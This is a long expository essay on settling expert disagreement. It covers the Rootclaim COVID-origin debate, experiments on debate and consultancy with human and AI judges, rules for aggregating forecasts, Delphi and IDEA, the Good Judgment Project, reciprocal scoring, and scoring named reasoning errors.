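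A judge who took the geometric average of the two debaters' odds on each piece of evidence would reward exaggeration. If Miller says the market favors a natural origin by 10,000 to 1 and Wilf says it favors neither side, the average is 100 to 1 for a natural origin. If Wilf says the furin cleavage site favors a laboratory origin by 20 to 1 and Miller says it favors neither side, the average is 4.5 to 1 for a laboratory origin. Together, these averages favor a natural origin by 22 to 1. But if Wilf had claimed a million to one for the furin cleavage site, as he says he could have, the total would have favored a laboratory origin by 10 to 1.

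The judges don't seem to have averaged the debaters' figures for the market. Wilf gave 2 to 1 and Miller 4,000 to 1, which have a geometric mean of about 90 to 1. The judges gave 2,000 to 1 and 1,000 to 1, so they had largely accepted Miller's argument. Both said that their calculations were secondary. Stansifer wrote 30,000 words about the evidence before attempting one, and doubted that it was an appropriate method.

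Wilf also objected that Miller was an exceptionally good debater. Miller seemed to remember every study and had slides ready for almost any challenge, and Wilf conceded in his closing argument that Miller probably knew more about the subject than anyone. Wilf now wants to hold such debates in writing and to hear more from the judges during the debate. Alexander supports both changes but doubts they would have changed the verdict. Miller's skill is hard to separate from his knowledge, and judges should give some weight to someone who has checked the details.

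### Whether anyone changed their mind

The debate did not persuade Wilf. By the end of it, Rootclaim had published a new analysis that gave a laboratory origin a higher probability than before. Alexander's estimate for a natural origin rose from about 50% to 90%. A prediction market on who would win started at 70% for Wilf and moved steadily towards Miller, though Alexander thinks that some of the later changes came from hints in the debaters' behavior. A separate market on where the virus came from moved less, from about 70% to 60% for a laboratory origin. Perhaps its traders thought Miller had won without being right, or most of them hadn't watched.

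Nobody can yet check the verdict against the truth. *Evidence and Echoes*, a Harvard teaching case, says the origin was still unknown when it was written. Tetlock's superforecasters, who studied the question at around the same time, put the probability of a natural origin at 75%. But they listed the debate among the ten sources they found especially interesting, so their forecast isn't an entirely independent check. Levin (2025), in *A Bayesian Assessment of the Origins of COVID-19*, multiplied the likelihood ratios for four pieces of evidence and got odds of 14,900 to 1 in favor of a laboratory origin. He thought even the pattern of cases among the market's vendors favored a laboratory, by 12 to 1.

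### Experiments with a hidden text

The first successful experiments on debate avoided this problem by using stories. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), people debated questions about science fiction stories that the judge had not read. Each question had two possible answers, one of them correct. The debaters, most of them from New York University's debate team, could read the whole story and show the judge short quotations from it. Together they could quote up to about 1.8% of an average story in each round.

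The judge gave a probability for each answer after every round and could then stop or continue. The judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. The deduction encouraged judges to stop once they expected to learn little more.

Michael and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single adviser who is assigned one answer to argue for, the correct one half the time. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, the researchers found no difference between the two methods.

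The comparison wasn't perfectly controlled, because the consultancies began four months after the debates. Judges learned the correct answer after every session, so those judging the consultancies may have had more practice. If so, debate's true advantage could be larger than ten points.

According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Khan and colleagues used the same design with language models in 2024 and found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges. Making the debaters more persuasive helped further.

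But both experiments mainly show that opponents can bring out hidden evidence. An adviser defending a false answer can leave out the sentence that refutes it, while an opponent can quote that sentence. The judges did have to interpret what they saw, since Michael and colleagues excluded questions that a sentence or two could settle. However, they used only questions that earlier readers with the story and unlimited time had all answered correctly, so nobody with full access to the evidence disagreed about the answer.

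Experts often disagree even when they have all read the same evidence. Van Treuren and Stansifer could look up the published studies of the market. But they needed to know how surprising it would be for an outbreak that began in a laboratory to surface there, which they could not learn from a quotation.

The results are weaker when there is no hidden text for judges to learn about. According to Carro and colleagues, a 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues found that debate did not consistently do better than asking the judge for an answer directly. They also cite a 2026 study by Elasky and colleagues, in which debate helped only if the debaters were better than the judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

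### Experiments on mistaken beliefs

Carro and colleagues tested whether debate can correct beliefs that people already hold. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. One topic was supersonic aircraft. Someone who thinks supersonic aircraft never existed is likely to believe that American policy on them in the 1970s concerned exploratory research, when it actually restricted an existing market. They arranged for about half of the judges to start with the wrong general belief.

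The human judges, recruited online, picked the statement they believed, read a debate, and picked again. The debaters were two copies of the AI model Claude Opus 4.5, each with three turns of up to 100 words. For the AI judges, Carro and colleagues chose models weaker than the debaters. The table shows how often judges were right. For AI judges, it includes only models that were not given a starting belief.

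| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the improvements for people and GPT-5.2, and the decline for Gemma, were statistically significant. Even after its decline, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 21 percentage points more often than people were, so these results don't show that people judged better than the AI models. The models had probably learned most of the facts in training, which left them less room to improve.

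To make the comparison fairer, Carro and colleagues also told AI judges to take the perspective of someone with a true or false general belief. Given a false belief, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 13.1% of the time before the debate and 8.1% after it, while Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 3.5% to 20.2%. The researchers told the judges to stay in character but also to change their answers if the reasons were strong enough, so a judge that stayed wrong may have been following the first instruction rather than failing to understand the debate.

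The result for people is weak evidence on its own, but two other groups support it. The percentages imply that 38 of the 92 people were right before the debate and 53 after. They started out worse than chance, and 92 people flipping coins would get at least 53 right about 9% of the time. The other two groups also read debates before discussing them, and both improved. Across all three groups, accuracy rose from about 48% to 59%, which is hard to attribute to luck.

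Another group read a debate on one claim and then answered a question about a related one. They were right 58.4% of the time, almost the same as people asked about the debated claim itself. This could mean they had corrected their general belief, but their accuracy was not significantly better than chance.

### One adviser or two

In the same study, people's accuracy in consultancy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. Carro and colleagues conclude that debate helps people, while consultancy makes them more confident without making them more accurate. The contrast is less certain than this suggests. The two groups ended up nine points apart, but with about 90 and 80 people in them, a difference that large would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. The ten-point difference in the experiment with stories is still the stronger evidence for debate over consultancy.

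When Claude Sonnet 4 judged with no assigned belief, a single adviser lowered its accuracy from 84.4% to 76.6%. A debate lowered it about as much, so hearing from the other side did not prevent the drop for this judge.

Consultancy is also a harsh comparison, because its adviser is wrong half the time and always argues as persuasively as possible. Most people consult experts who are usually right. If an expert is right 90% of the time, someone who believes them will do better than the judges in the story debates, who were right 84% of the time. Debate is most useful when people don't know whether they can trust the expert, or when experts with equally good records disagree.

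### What can distort a verdict

Skilled advocacy seems to help judges when both sides have it. Michael and colleagues found some evidence that more skilled debaters make debate more accurate and consultancy less accurate. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had missed an important argument or quotation. But the debaters in that experiment were supposed to be about equally skilled, and Carro and colleagues used the same AI model for both sides. Neither experiment shows what happens when one side is much more skilled, which was Wilf's complaint. An experiment could test this by pairing a strong debater with a weak one and having each defend the correct answer in half the debates.

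The effect of judges' prior beliefs depended on the judge. People who were unsure before the debate improved by about four points more than people who were confident, though this could be chance. Debate pushed Claude Sonnet 4 further towards its assigned belief, making it more accurate if that belief was true and less accurate if it was false. In the story experiment, the judges had almost no prior beliefs, starting between 45% and 55% in 91% of debates.

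Judges may also favor whoever speaks second. Carro and colleagues cite their earlier 2025 study as evidence of this, so they had both debaters write at the same time and ran each debate again with the order of the arguments swapped. Dishonest debaters often took longer to write, so Michael and colleagues hid the timing by showing the judge each round's speeches only when both were ready.

Choosing the judges may be the hardest part. Wilf and Miller settled on theirs quickly, but Wilf's plan for a similar debate on vaccines with the businessman Steve Kirsch had been stalled for a year over the choice of judges. Alexander thinks good judges are available only when many intelligent people are undecided. Sensible people already reject the flat Earth, for example, so flat-Earthers wouldn't accept them as judges, and anyone still undecided would be too strange to trust.

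Using several judges helps if they vote. When Carro and colleagues grouped people and took a majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Weighting votes by confidence gave 65.3%. Discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after.

Discussion made some AI panels less accurate. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%, mainly because panels with a correct majority sometimes switched to the wrong answer. Panels of seven did no better than panels of three. In panels of seven that mixed several AI models, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. But those panels' members were also assigned different personalities, so it isn't clear that the mix of models caused the improvement.

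### Questions with no answer key

How much a judge's verdict should change a reader's mind depends on how often judges of that kind are right. Suppose a reader gives a claim a 20% chance of being true, and a judge then rules that it is true. If such judges are right 84% of the time, whichever side is correct, the reader should raise the chance to 57%. If they are right 57.6% of the time, the reader should raise it only to 25%.

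Neither figure applies to a dispute like the one about COVID-19. The online judges read about 600 words on a subject they knew little about, while van Treuren and Stansifer each worked for about 100 hours. The extra time should have made van Treuren and Stansifer more accurate, but their question was also much harder. In the experiments, whoever wrote the questions knew the correct answer, although domain experts had not checked the statements that Carro and colleagues wrote.

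A judge's confidence gives some indication of whether the judge is right. Among people who had read a debate on the claim they were judging, 61.3% were right. About 28% of these judges rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100, and 75% of that group were right. This may not hold in other disputes, as Michael and colleagues found that their most confident judges were overconfident.

Organisers could also measure how reliable the procedure is. Alexander suggests that Wilf train five people in Rootclaim's method and see whether they reach similar answers without comparing notes. Judges could be tested the same way, with several panels hearing the same dispute separately. Ideally each panel would hear different debaters, because panels that watch the same two people may all make the same mistake. If the panels disagree, a single panel's verdict deserves little trust. Even panels that agree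 may share a false assumption, so organisers would also need to test them on disputes with known answers, such as old scientific controversies that the judges haven't heard of, and count how often they get those right.

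## Combining many judgments instead of choosing between them

Carro and colleagues got more accurate verdicts by counting the votes of several judges. An organiser can also skip the debate and aggregate the experts' own forecasts.

The average of Ana's 39% and Ben's 5% is 22%, which neither of them believes. An investor who sees only the average won't know that Ana and Ben still disagree about how long it takes to build a first fusion plant. But she can use the number today, even if they never agree.

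Averaging comes with a guarantee, which Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, call the diversity prediction theorem:

squared error of the average = average squared error − variance of the forecasts.

If no fusion plant supplies a grid by 2040, Ana's and Ben's Brier scores will average 0.077, while their average forecast of 22% will score 0.048 (lower is better). If one does, their scores will average 0.637, and the 22% forecast will score 0.608. The difference in both cases is 0.029, which is the variance of their forecasts. So the average forecast does better, on average, than an expert picked at random, and its advantage grows as the experts' forecasts get further apart. It can't beat the better of the two forecasts on a single yes-or-no question, but over many questions it can beat both people if each is sometimes closer.

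### Four rules

Suppose five forecasters give an event probabilities of 1%, 10%, 15%, 20% and 60%. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)), and L is the average of the five log-odds.

| Rule | Formula | Result | If the 1% were 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | (p₁ + … + pₙ) / n | 21.2% | 21.0% |
| Median | Middle forecast | 15.0% | 15.0% |
| Average of log-odds | 1 / (1 + e^(−L)) | 13.0% | 5.6% |
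| Extremising, with a = 1.5 | 1 / (1 + e^(−aL)) | 5.5% | 1.4% |

The mean is a sensible default, but it is almost the same whether one person says 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000. That difference matters a lot for rare disasters. Averaging the log-odds gives it more weight, which helps if the person with the extreme forecast knows something but hurts if they are careless. A single forecast of 0% makes the result 0%. The median is the safest choice when some people may have misread the question or typed 99 instead of 1.

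The choice of rule can matter even more for quantities. Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich how many murders Switzerland had registered in 2006. The answer was 198. The students' mean guess was 838 because a few guessed far too high, but the median was 170 and the geometric mean, which is calculated by averaging the logarithms of the guesses, was 174.

Extremising pushes the combined forecast away from 50%, so the group can end up more confident than any of its members. This might be right if the members have different information. Suppose two doctors both start at 50% on a diagnosis. Each runs a different test, and each test alone justifies odds of 4 to 1, so both doctors say 80%. Someone who saw both results would multiply the odds and get 16 to 1, or 94%. Extremising with a = 2 gives the same answer. If both doctors had read the same test, the combined forecast should stay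 at 80%. The correct amount of extremising therefore depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps, which the person combining the forecasts often doesn't know.

The formula also assumes a starting probability of 50%. Suppose instead that 10% of such patients have the disease, and each test alone raises that to 20%. The two tests together should raise it to 36%, but extremising with a = 2 would lower it to 6%.

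With enough past results, an organiser can calculate the weights instead of choosing them. Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, did this for 1,121 pairs of AI forecasters. The plain mean did at least as well as both members in 66% of pairs, and the average of log-odds did so in 61%. The researchers then fitted a weight to each model on half of the data and tested the weighted sum on the other half, where it did at least as well as both members in 96% of pairs. The weights didn't have to add up to 1, so they could also correct for models whose probabilities were generally too high. But the method needs a long record. Each pair had about 500 or more scored answers, far more than most human experts have.

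### Averaging the parts or the whole

Ana and Ben split their fusion question into three steps, so they could average their answers at each step instead of at the end. The two methods give different results.

| | Demonstration | Financing | Delivery | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.39 |
| Ben | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.41 | |

The product of the three averages is 0.20, and the average of the two products is 0.22.

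That gap is small, but it can be much larger. Suppose one expert gives two steps 90% and 10%, and another gives them 10% and 90%. Both think the event has a 9% chance. The average for each step is 50%, and the product of the averages is 25%, nearly three times what either expert believes. With two steps, the average of the products equals the product of the averages plus the covariance of the experts' answers to the two steps. The average of the products is therefore higher than the product of the averages when the same person is more optimistic about both steps, and lower when optimism about one step goes with pessimism about the other. Averaging log-odds doesn't remove the gap. For Ana and Ben, it gives 16% when applied to the whole question and 18% when applied to each step.

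Averaging the final answers assumes that either Ana or Ben has the right picture, with an even chance of each. In that case, news that somebody had demonstrated and financed a reactor would be evidence for Ana, because she thought both more likely than Ben did. Her weight should then rise from 50% to 57%, which raises the combined figure for delivery from 41% to 45%. Multiplying the steps with weights revised in this way gives 22%. Taking a plain average at each step leaves out this evidence, much as Silver ignored what Trump's early successes would show about his later chances.

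Combining the steps separately makes more sense if the experts know about different things. If Ana is a plasma physicist and Ben builds power stations, the group might use her 0.80 for demonstration, his 0.12 for delivery and the average for financing, and get 6%.

### When majorities contradict themselves

Groups that vote yes or no can run into a worse version of this problem. Suppose three scientists have to say whether a chemical in drinking water is harming people. They agree that the chemical is doing harm if and only if it is toxic at some dose and people are drinking that much.

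| | Toxic at that dose? | Do people drink that much? | Is it harming people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First scientist | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second scientist | Yes | No | No |
| Third scientist | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each scientist is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Legal scholars had noticed the same problem in courts with several judges. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that changing the voting threshold won't fix it. They showed that no rule can always give the group a complete and consistent set of views if it accepts any consistent set of opinions, counts everyone equally, and decides every proposition in the same way from the votes on that proposition alone.

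A group can vote on the premises and deduce the conclusion, or vote on the conclusion and give no collective reasons. An agency that must defend its decision in public has good reason to vote on the premises, because it would struggle to explain why it had ruled the chemical harmless after finding that it was toxic and that people were drinking it.

Neither method is clearly more accurate. Suppose each scientist has a 70% chance of being right about each premise, independently of everything else. If the chemical is harming people, voting on the premises detects this 61% of the time, and voting on the conclusion only 49%. If the chemical isn't toxic but people are drinking enough of it, voting on the premises raises a false alarm 17% of the time, compared with 11% for voting on the conclusion. When all four combinations of true and false premises are equally likely, both methods are wrong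 about 19% of the time. The choice then depends on whether a missed danger is worse than a false alarm.

In a large group, voting on the premises is much more reliable than voting on the conclusion. When both premises are true, each member still has only a 49% chance of getting both right, so a vote on the conclusion will usually reject it however many people take part. Votes on the separate premises become almost certain to be right as the group grows, provided that people's errors are independent. That is doubtful if they have all read the same toxicology report.

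### Delphi and IDEA

All these rules work on forecasts people have already made. Delphi, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, also tries to improve the forecasts before anyone combines them:

1. A coordinator sends each expert the questions, and the experts answer privately with their reasons.
2. The coordinator sends everyone a summary of the answers and reasons, without names.
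3. The experts revise their answers or explain why they haven't.
4. They repeat this until the answers stop changing much, usually after a few rounds.
5. The coordinator reports the group's answer, often the median, and how widely the answers still vary.

Anonymity makes it harder to defer to the most senior person and less embarrassing to change one's mind. *An assessment of methods to improve individual and institutional decision-making*, a review by Paal on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that studies of the method have had mixed results. Some have found large improvements, and the method's supporters blame the poor results on bad implementation. They may be right, but their explanation would be more convincing if they had said in advance what counts as a good implementation.

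The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) keeps the private answers but lets people talk:

1. Investigate: each expert researches the question alone, then privately gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best estimate, in that order.
2. Discuss: a facilitator shows everyone the estimates without names. The group talks about the evidence, the reasons for the differences, and what the question means.
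3. Estimate: each expert privately gives a second set of answers.
4. Aggregate: the facilitator combines the second set, usually by taking the mean.

Participants don't have to agree in step 2. The discussion could show Ana and Ben that they had assumed different financing dates, which a Delphi summary might not reveal. Researchers have since used IDEA to predict which published findings will replicate.

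### Does it help to see other people's answers?

Both protocols show people what others think, and Lorenz and colleagues argue that this can be harmful. In their experiment, 144 students sat in separate cubicles, 12 to a session, and estimated each of six facts about Switzerland five times. After each round, they saw the group's mean on some questions, everyone's answers on others, and no information about other people's answers on the rest. They earned more money for answers closer to the truth and nothing for agreeing with each other.

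When students saw other people's answers, their own converged and they became more confident, but the group's geometric mean didn't become significantly more accurate. The truth also ended up closer to the edge of the range of answers. Lorenz and colleagues measured this by counting how many of the 12 answers lay on each side of the truth and taking the smaller number, so the best possible score was 6. Seeing other people's answers lowered the score by about 1.

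However, the group's error fell slightly, especially when students saw the mean. Most of them had guessed too low, and the mean was too high, so it pulled their answers up towards the truth. The diversity prediction theorem also implies that if a group's answers become less varied while its collective error stays the same, its members have become more accurate on average. Some of the students' extra confidence may have been justified, but an outsider who takes 12 similar answers for 12 independent confirmations is still misled.

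The students saw numbers but not the reasons behind them. Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017) let people discuss their answers in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds*. At a public event in Buenos Aires, 5,180 people working alone had 20 seconds to answer each of eight questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. They then formed groups of five, which had one minute per question to agree on answers to four of the questions. Finally, everyone answered all eight again alone.

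The main analysis used the 280 groups with complete data. The average of four group answers had an error 49% lower than the average of all 1,400 members' first answers. One or two group answers were no better than the first answers of the five or ten people in those groups. People's second answers were also better than their first. A second attempt alone doesn't explain this improvement, because the crowd's average improved by less than 3% on questions people hadn't discussed.

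Large crowds can be less accurate than four small groups because averaging removes only the errors that people don't share. If most people guess too low, the average of 1,400 guesses will be too low. The groups' answers were less biased than the averages of their members' first answers. They were also more accurate than the answers given by seven simple rules the groups might have followed, such as taking the median or copying the most confident member. In a later experiment, 100 students said that sharing arguments had contributed more to their decisions than any such rule.

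Discussion made the answers within each group more similar but increased the differences between groups. Taking second answers from people in different groups, instead of from whole groups, cut the error by a further 26%. An organiser with 20 experts might therefore do better with four separate discussions than with one large meeting.

The size of the effect is uncertain. The researchers resampled the same 280 groups 1,000 times and tested the differences across those samples, so some of their p-values are extremely small (one is 10⁻⁴⁴) and mean little. All the comparisons rest on four discussed questions. The later experiment repeated the main result with 20 new groups, but on the same questions. Navajas and colleagues also used the arithmetic mean as the crowd's estimate, after removing extreme outliers, and the median of all 5,180 people might have been more accurate.

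One experiment tested the effect of seeing numbers and the other tested discussion, so they don't contradict each other. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four datasets with 2,885 people and found that, even without discussion, the effect of social influence depends on how people's first guesses are distributed as well as on who influences whom. Discussion should help most when someone can show the others that an answer is right. Paal cites a study in which 9% of individuals solved a set of logic puzzles, compared with 75% of small groups. Discussion should help less with questions about fusion in 2040, because few arguments about them are as conclusive as the solution to a puzzle.

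### The Good Judgment Project

The Good Judgment Project tested teams on real forecasts. In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for American intelligence agencies, started a forecasting tournament between research groups. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, who had arbitrated between Kahneman and Hertwig, led the project and recruited 3,365 volunteers. Over four years the tournament covered about 500 questions, such as whether the euro would fall below $1.20 within a year.

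Some volunteers forecast alone, and the project put others in online teams that shared information and divided up the research. It also trained some of the volunteers. Each year it picked the top 2% as superforecasters and put them in teams together. Project staff then combined everyone's forecasts, giving more weight to people who had good records and updated often. They extremised the result, which means they moved the combined probability closer to 0% or 100%.

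The project reported that its best forecasts were 35–72% more accurate than those of four rival research groups. They also beat a prediction market of intelligence analysts with access to classified information by about 34%. Paal's review attributes the largest improvement to selecting good forecasters. Superforecasters scored 30–40% better than the whole pool, while working in teams helped only "somewhat". The extremised forecasts of the best superforecaster teams beat the combined forecast of all the project's volunteers by 10%. That gain is modest given the effort of finding superforecasters, and an organisation without any could get most of the benefit by combining a large crowd's forecasts with a good formula.

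A Norwegian tournament raises some doubt about how much teams contribute. From 2017, the country's defence research institute collected forecasts from 1,375 people on 240 questions, with no training or teams. Its best forecasters had a standardised score of −0.36, almost the same as the −0.37 for the first forecasts of the project's superforecasters. But a standardised score measures how far someone is ahead of the other participants, and the Norwegian participants were less accurate overall. The two groups may therefore have differed in accuracy despite similar scores.

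The Good Judgment Project also didn't record how long people worked. Teams and superforecasters may have done better partly because they did more research, in which case an organisation would have to pay for those hours to get the same results.

### Scoring forecasts that have no answer

Weighting people by their records, or paying them for accuracy, requires questions that resolve. Nobody will ever learn how many Americans would have died in 2020 under a policy the government didn't adopt. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose a way to reward effort on such questions:

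1. Recruit forecasters with good records and divide them into two teams that can't communicate.
2. Ask both teams the same questions.
3. Pay each forecaster according to how close their forecast is to the other team's median.

If everyone expects the others to look for the truth, each person can best predict the others' answers by looking for it too. *Mantic Monday 11/15*, on Astral Codex Ten, calls the accurate answer a Schelling point, meaning an answer people can settle on without communicating.

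Suppose Anna, Bob and Charlie have to say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if all three give the same number. They could all say zero without doing any work, and none would gain by changing their answer. They could also all copy the first figure they find online. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does careful research, and expect that careful research would lead them to the same number, they can win only by doing it too.

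Karger and colleagues first tested the method on questions whose answers could later be checked. In June 2021 they asked 1,284 people recruited online to forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including COVID-19 cases and oil prices. They randomly assigned people to three groups and offered five $100 prizes in each. The first group's prizes went to the people whose forecasts were closest to the outcomes, the second group's to those closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and the third group's to people chosen by lottery. The table shows the typical standardised error, where lower is better.

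| | Best estimate | Full range of estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Scored against the outcome | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Scored against the superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |

Reciprocal scoring worked as well as ordinary scoring for best estimates, and slightly but significantly worse when people also had to say how uncertain they were. However, this test was easier than what the method will face in practice, because the panel of superforecasters was competing to be closest to the real outcomes. On a question with no answer, the panel would be trying to guess what another panel thinks.

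The second study did have two panels, which were teams of about a dozen forecasters with excellent records. In the summer of 2020, they estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 that year and the next. They then re-estimated the number for each of 13 policies or bundles of policies, assuming the government introduced it immediately.

The last condition prevents a misleading comparison. Suppose a government would order people to wear masks only in a bad year, when 400,000 people would die without the order and 360,000 with it. In a good year it gives no order, and 200,000 people die. A forecaster should then predict 360,000 deaths if there is a mask order and 200,000 if there isn't. Masks would appear to increase deaths, even though the order saves 40,000 lives in a bad year.

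The two teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. They expected the most benefit from combining compulsory masks, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order, which they thought would save over 40,000 lives in 2020. Some later research supports their ranking. For example, they placed a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people second from last, and a European study also found that limits on large gatherings were among the least effective measures. But they ranked the stay-at-home order as the best single policy, and several later studies found only weak evidence for such orders. Karger and colleagues suggest that the order they asked about was stricter than most of the orders American states adopted.

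### Rewarding shared error

One objection to reciprocal scoring is that it rewards people for making the same mistake. The forecasters' median for deaths in 2020 was 280,000, and the actual number was just under 379,000. Someone who had correctly predicted 379,000 would have earned less than someone who predicted 280,000. For 2021 they predicted about 110,000 deaths, but nearly 317,000 people had died by the end of September.

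A forecaster who expects others to be wrong also has a reason to copy them. Karger and colleagues model a forecaster who cares about the truth with weight α and about the prize with weight π. Her best forecast is then

(α × her own estimate + π × what she expects others to say) / (α + π).

If someone believes 40%, expects the others to say 20%, and cares three times as much about the prize as about the truth, she should say 25%. The model assumes that everyone's information is centred on the truth, which rules out the shared error that critics worry about. Her own estimate is then also her best guess of what the others will say, so this conflict doesn't arise.

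Karger and colleagues reply that forecasters with strong records are known to be well calibrated, so participants wouldn't benefit from assuming that they are biased. They recommend large teams so that people don't ignore evidence that the other team may not have. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, there is only a 0.5% chance that the whole team will miss it. After the COVID-19 study, 12 of the 19 forecasters who completed a survey said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said their reports had sometimes differed from their beliefs, by about 15% on average.

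This fairly answers the worry about deliberate copying, but it does less to address errors that nobody notices. Both teams may have read the same epidemiological models, and a good record on questions about the next few months doesn't show that someone is unbiased about the next century. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used reciprocal scoring for its long-run questions, where this problem matters most.

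Shared error does less harm when forecasts are used to compare options. If the forecasters underestimated deaths by about the same proportion under every policy, their ranking of the policies would still be right. An organiser could also include some questions that will resolve soon, without telling forecasters which ones will count, and pay for accuracy on those. Anyone who copied the expected consensus would then lose money whenever it was wrong.

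## Naming recurring reasoning errors

Averaging forecasts can't remove a mistake that most forecasters share, and reciprocal scoring may reward it. Somebody has to find the mistake in the reasoning, which is easier if that kind of mistake is familiar and has a name.

A named error is a recurring mistake of reasoning that has a label and a description, so that other people can recognise it. It differs from a factual mistake and from a difference of judgment. Suppose Ana says there is an 87% chance that builders will finish a fusion plant in time, and Ben objects. He might have any of these complaints:

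- Ana misread the builders' schedule, which allows nine years instead of six. This is a factual mistake, and she can correct it by reading the schedule again.
- Ana studied the schedule but never asked how long other first-of-a-kind power stations took to build. This is a named error, the inside view, and she can make it even if every fact she cites is correct.
- Ana looked at those power stations but thinks a fusion plant will be more like a gas plant than a nuclear one. This is a difference of judgment. Ben may think she is wrong, but he can't point to a step she left out.

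### A list for the moderator

The main argument for labeling recurring errors is that it saves work. Someone who knows the term "inside view" has a reason to look for missing comparisons with similar cases, and can point one out in a few words instead of explaining the psychology of planning. Shared labels also make errors easier to count, since critics might otherwise describe the same mistake differently. A moderator who records the errors in 20 debates might find that one keeps coming up, and could warn the next debaters about it.

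The table shows a short list that a moderator might use. The names come from the 60 reasoning patterns compiled in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026). The last column gives example questions the moderator could ask.

| Name | What the person does | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Inside view | Considers only the case at hand | What happened in similar cases? |
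| Confirmation bias | Cites evidence for a favoured answer without looking for evidence against it | What did you look for that could have proved you wrong? |
| Extreme confidence | Says that something will or won't happen, or is nearly certain | How often are you wrong when you are this sure? |
| Simplification bias | Reduces a complicated situation to a simple one | What else could change the outcome? |
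| Clustering illusion | Sees a trend in a handful of events | How many cases are there, and did you test for a trend? |
| Forecast and rationale misalign | Gives a probability that doesn't match the reasons | Your reasons sound like a toss-up, so why 90%? |

The moderator could use the list like this:

1. Before the debate, both sides agree on the list and on an example of each error.
2. A debater who alleges an error quotes the sentence or number that contains it.
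3. The same debater says what a corrected argument would look like and roughly how much it would change the forecast.
4. The other side corrects the argument or explains why the label doesn't fit.
5. The moderator records the result, and the judge ignores any label that nobody has tied to a particular sentence or number.

Step 3 is meant to stop people from collecting trivial errors. If Ana looks up the other power stations and lowers her 87% to 50%, her forecast for fusion power by 2040 falls from 39% to 23%, so Ben's objection was worth making. If the objection would have moved her forecast by only half a percentage point, he should have raised a different one.

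### Sixty patterns in 55,463 explanations

Karvetski and colleagues examined whether patterns like these go with worse forecasts. They used explanations that volunteers in the Good Judgment Project wrote for their forecasts between 2011 and 2015. They kept each person's first explanation on each yes-or-no question and dropped any shorter than ten words, which left 55,463 explanations with a median length of 35 words.

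In 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o read each explanation along with the question and forecast. It scored each of the 60 patterns 0 for no sign, 1 for some sign and 2 for a clear sign. This cost about $400. The researchers had recorded in advance that they expected 21 patterns to go with worse accuracy and most of the others, such as statistical reasoning, to go with better accuracy. They then combined the scores into a single number using LASSO, a statistical method that ignores patterns that add little. They always tested the formula on data they hadn't used to fit it.

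This composite score correlated at 0.19 with the accuracy of a single forecast relative to other recent forecasts on the same question, and at 0.51 with a forecaster's average accuracy over a season. For older methods, which mostly count types of words, the correlations were 0.06 and 0.39.

A correlation of 0.19 is small. If both measures followed bell curves, a forecast whose explanation scored in the top half would be in the more accurate half 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For forecasters, the figure would be 67%. It is lower for single forecasts largely because of luck. Someone who correctly gives an event a 10% chance will get a bad score one time in ten, and this evens out only over many questions.

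Extreme confidence and confirmation bias counted most heavily against accuracy in the formula for single forecasts. In the formula for forecasters, simplification bias counted most heavily, followed by a mismatch between forecast and reasons and then by the inside view. Over 90% of the patterns with a clear correlation went in the expected direction. One exception was complaining that a situation is too complex to forecast. The researchers had listed this as a fault, but forecasters who did it more were slightly more accurate (a correlation of 0.12).

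Weak reasoning was easier to detect than excellent reasoning. Karvetski and colleagues sorted the forecasts into nine equal groups by composite score. Between the lowest group and the third-lowest, the average Brier score improved by 0.09 relative to the crowd. It improved by only 0.01 across the middle three groups and 0.02 across the top three. A list of errors may therefore help a moderator throw out a careless argument, but it will be less useful when both experts have prepared well.

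GPT-4o could have memorized how events between 2011 and 2015 turned out, and marked down explanations for forecasts that were wrong. The researchers checked this with 42,809 explanations of forecasts about the summer of 2025, after the model's training data ended. The correlations were 0.16 and 0.46, so memorization can't explain much of the result.

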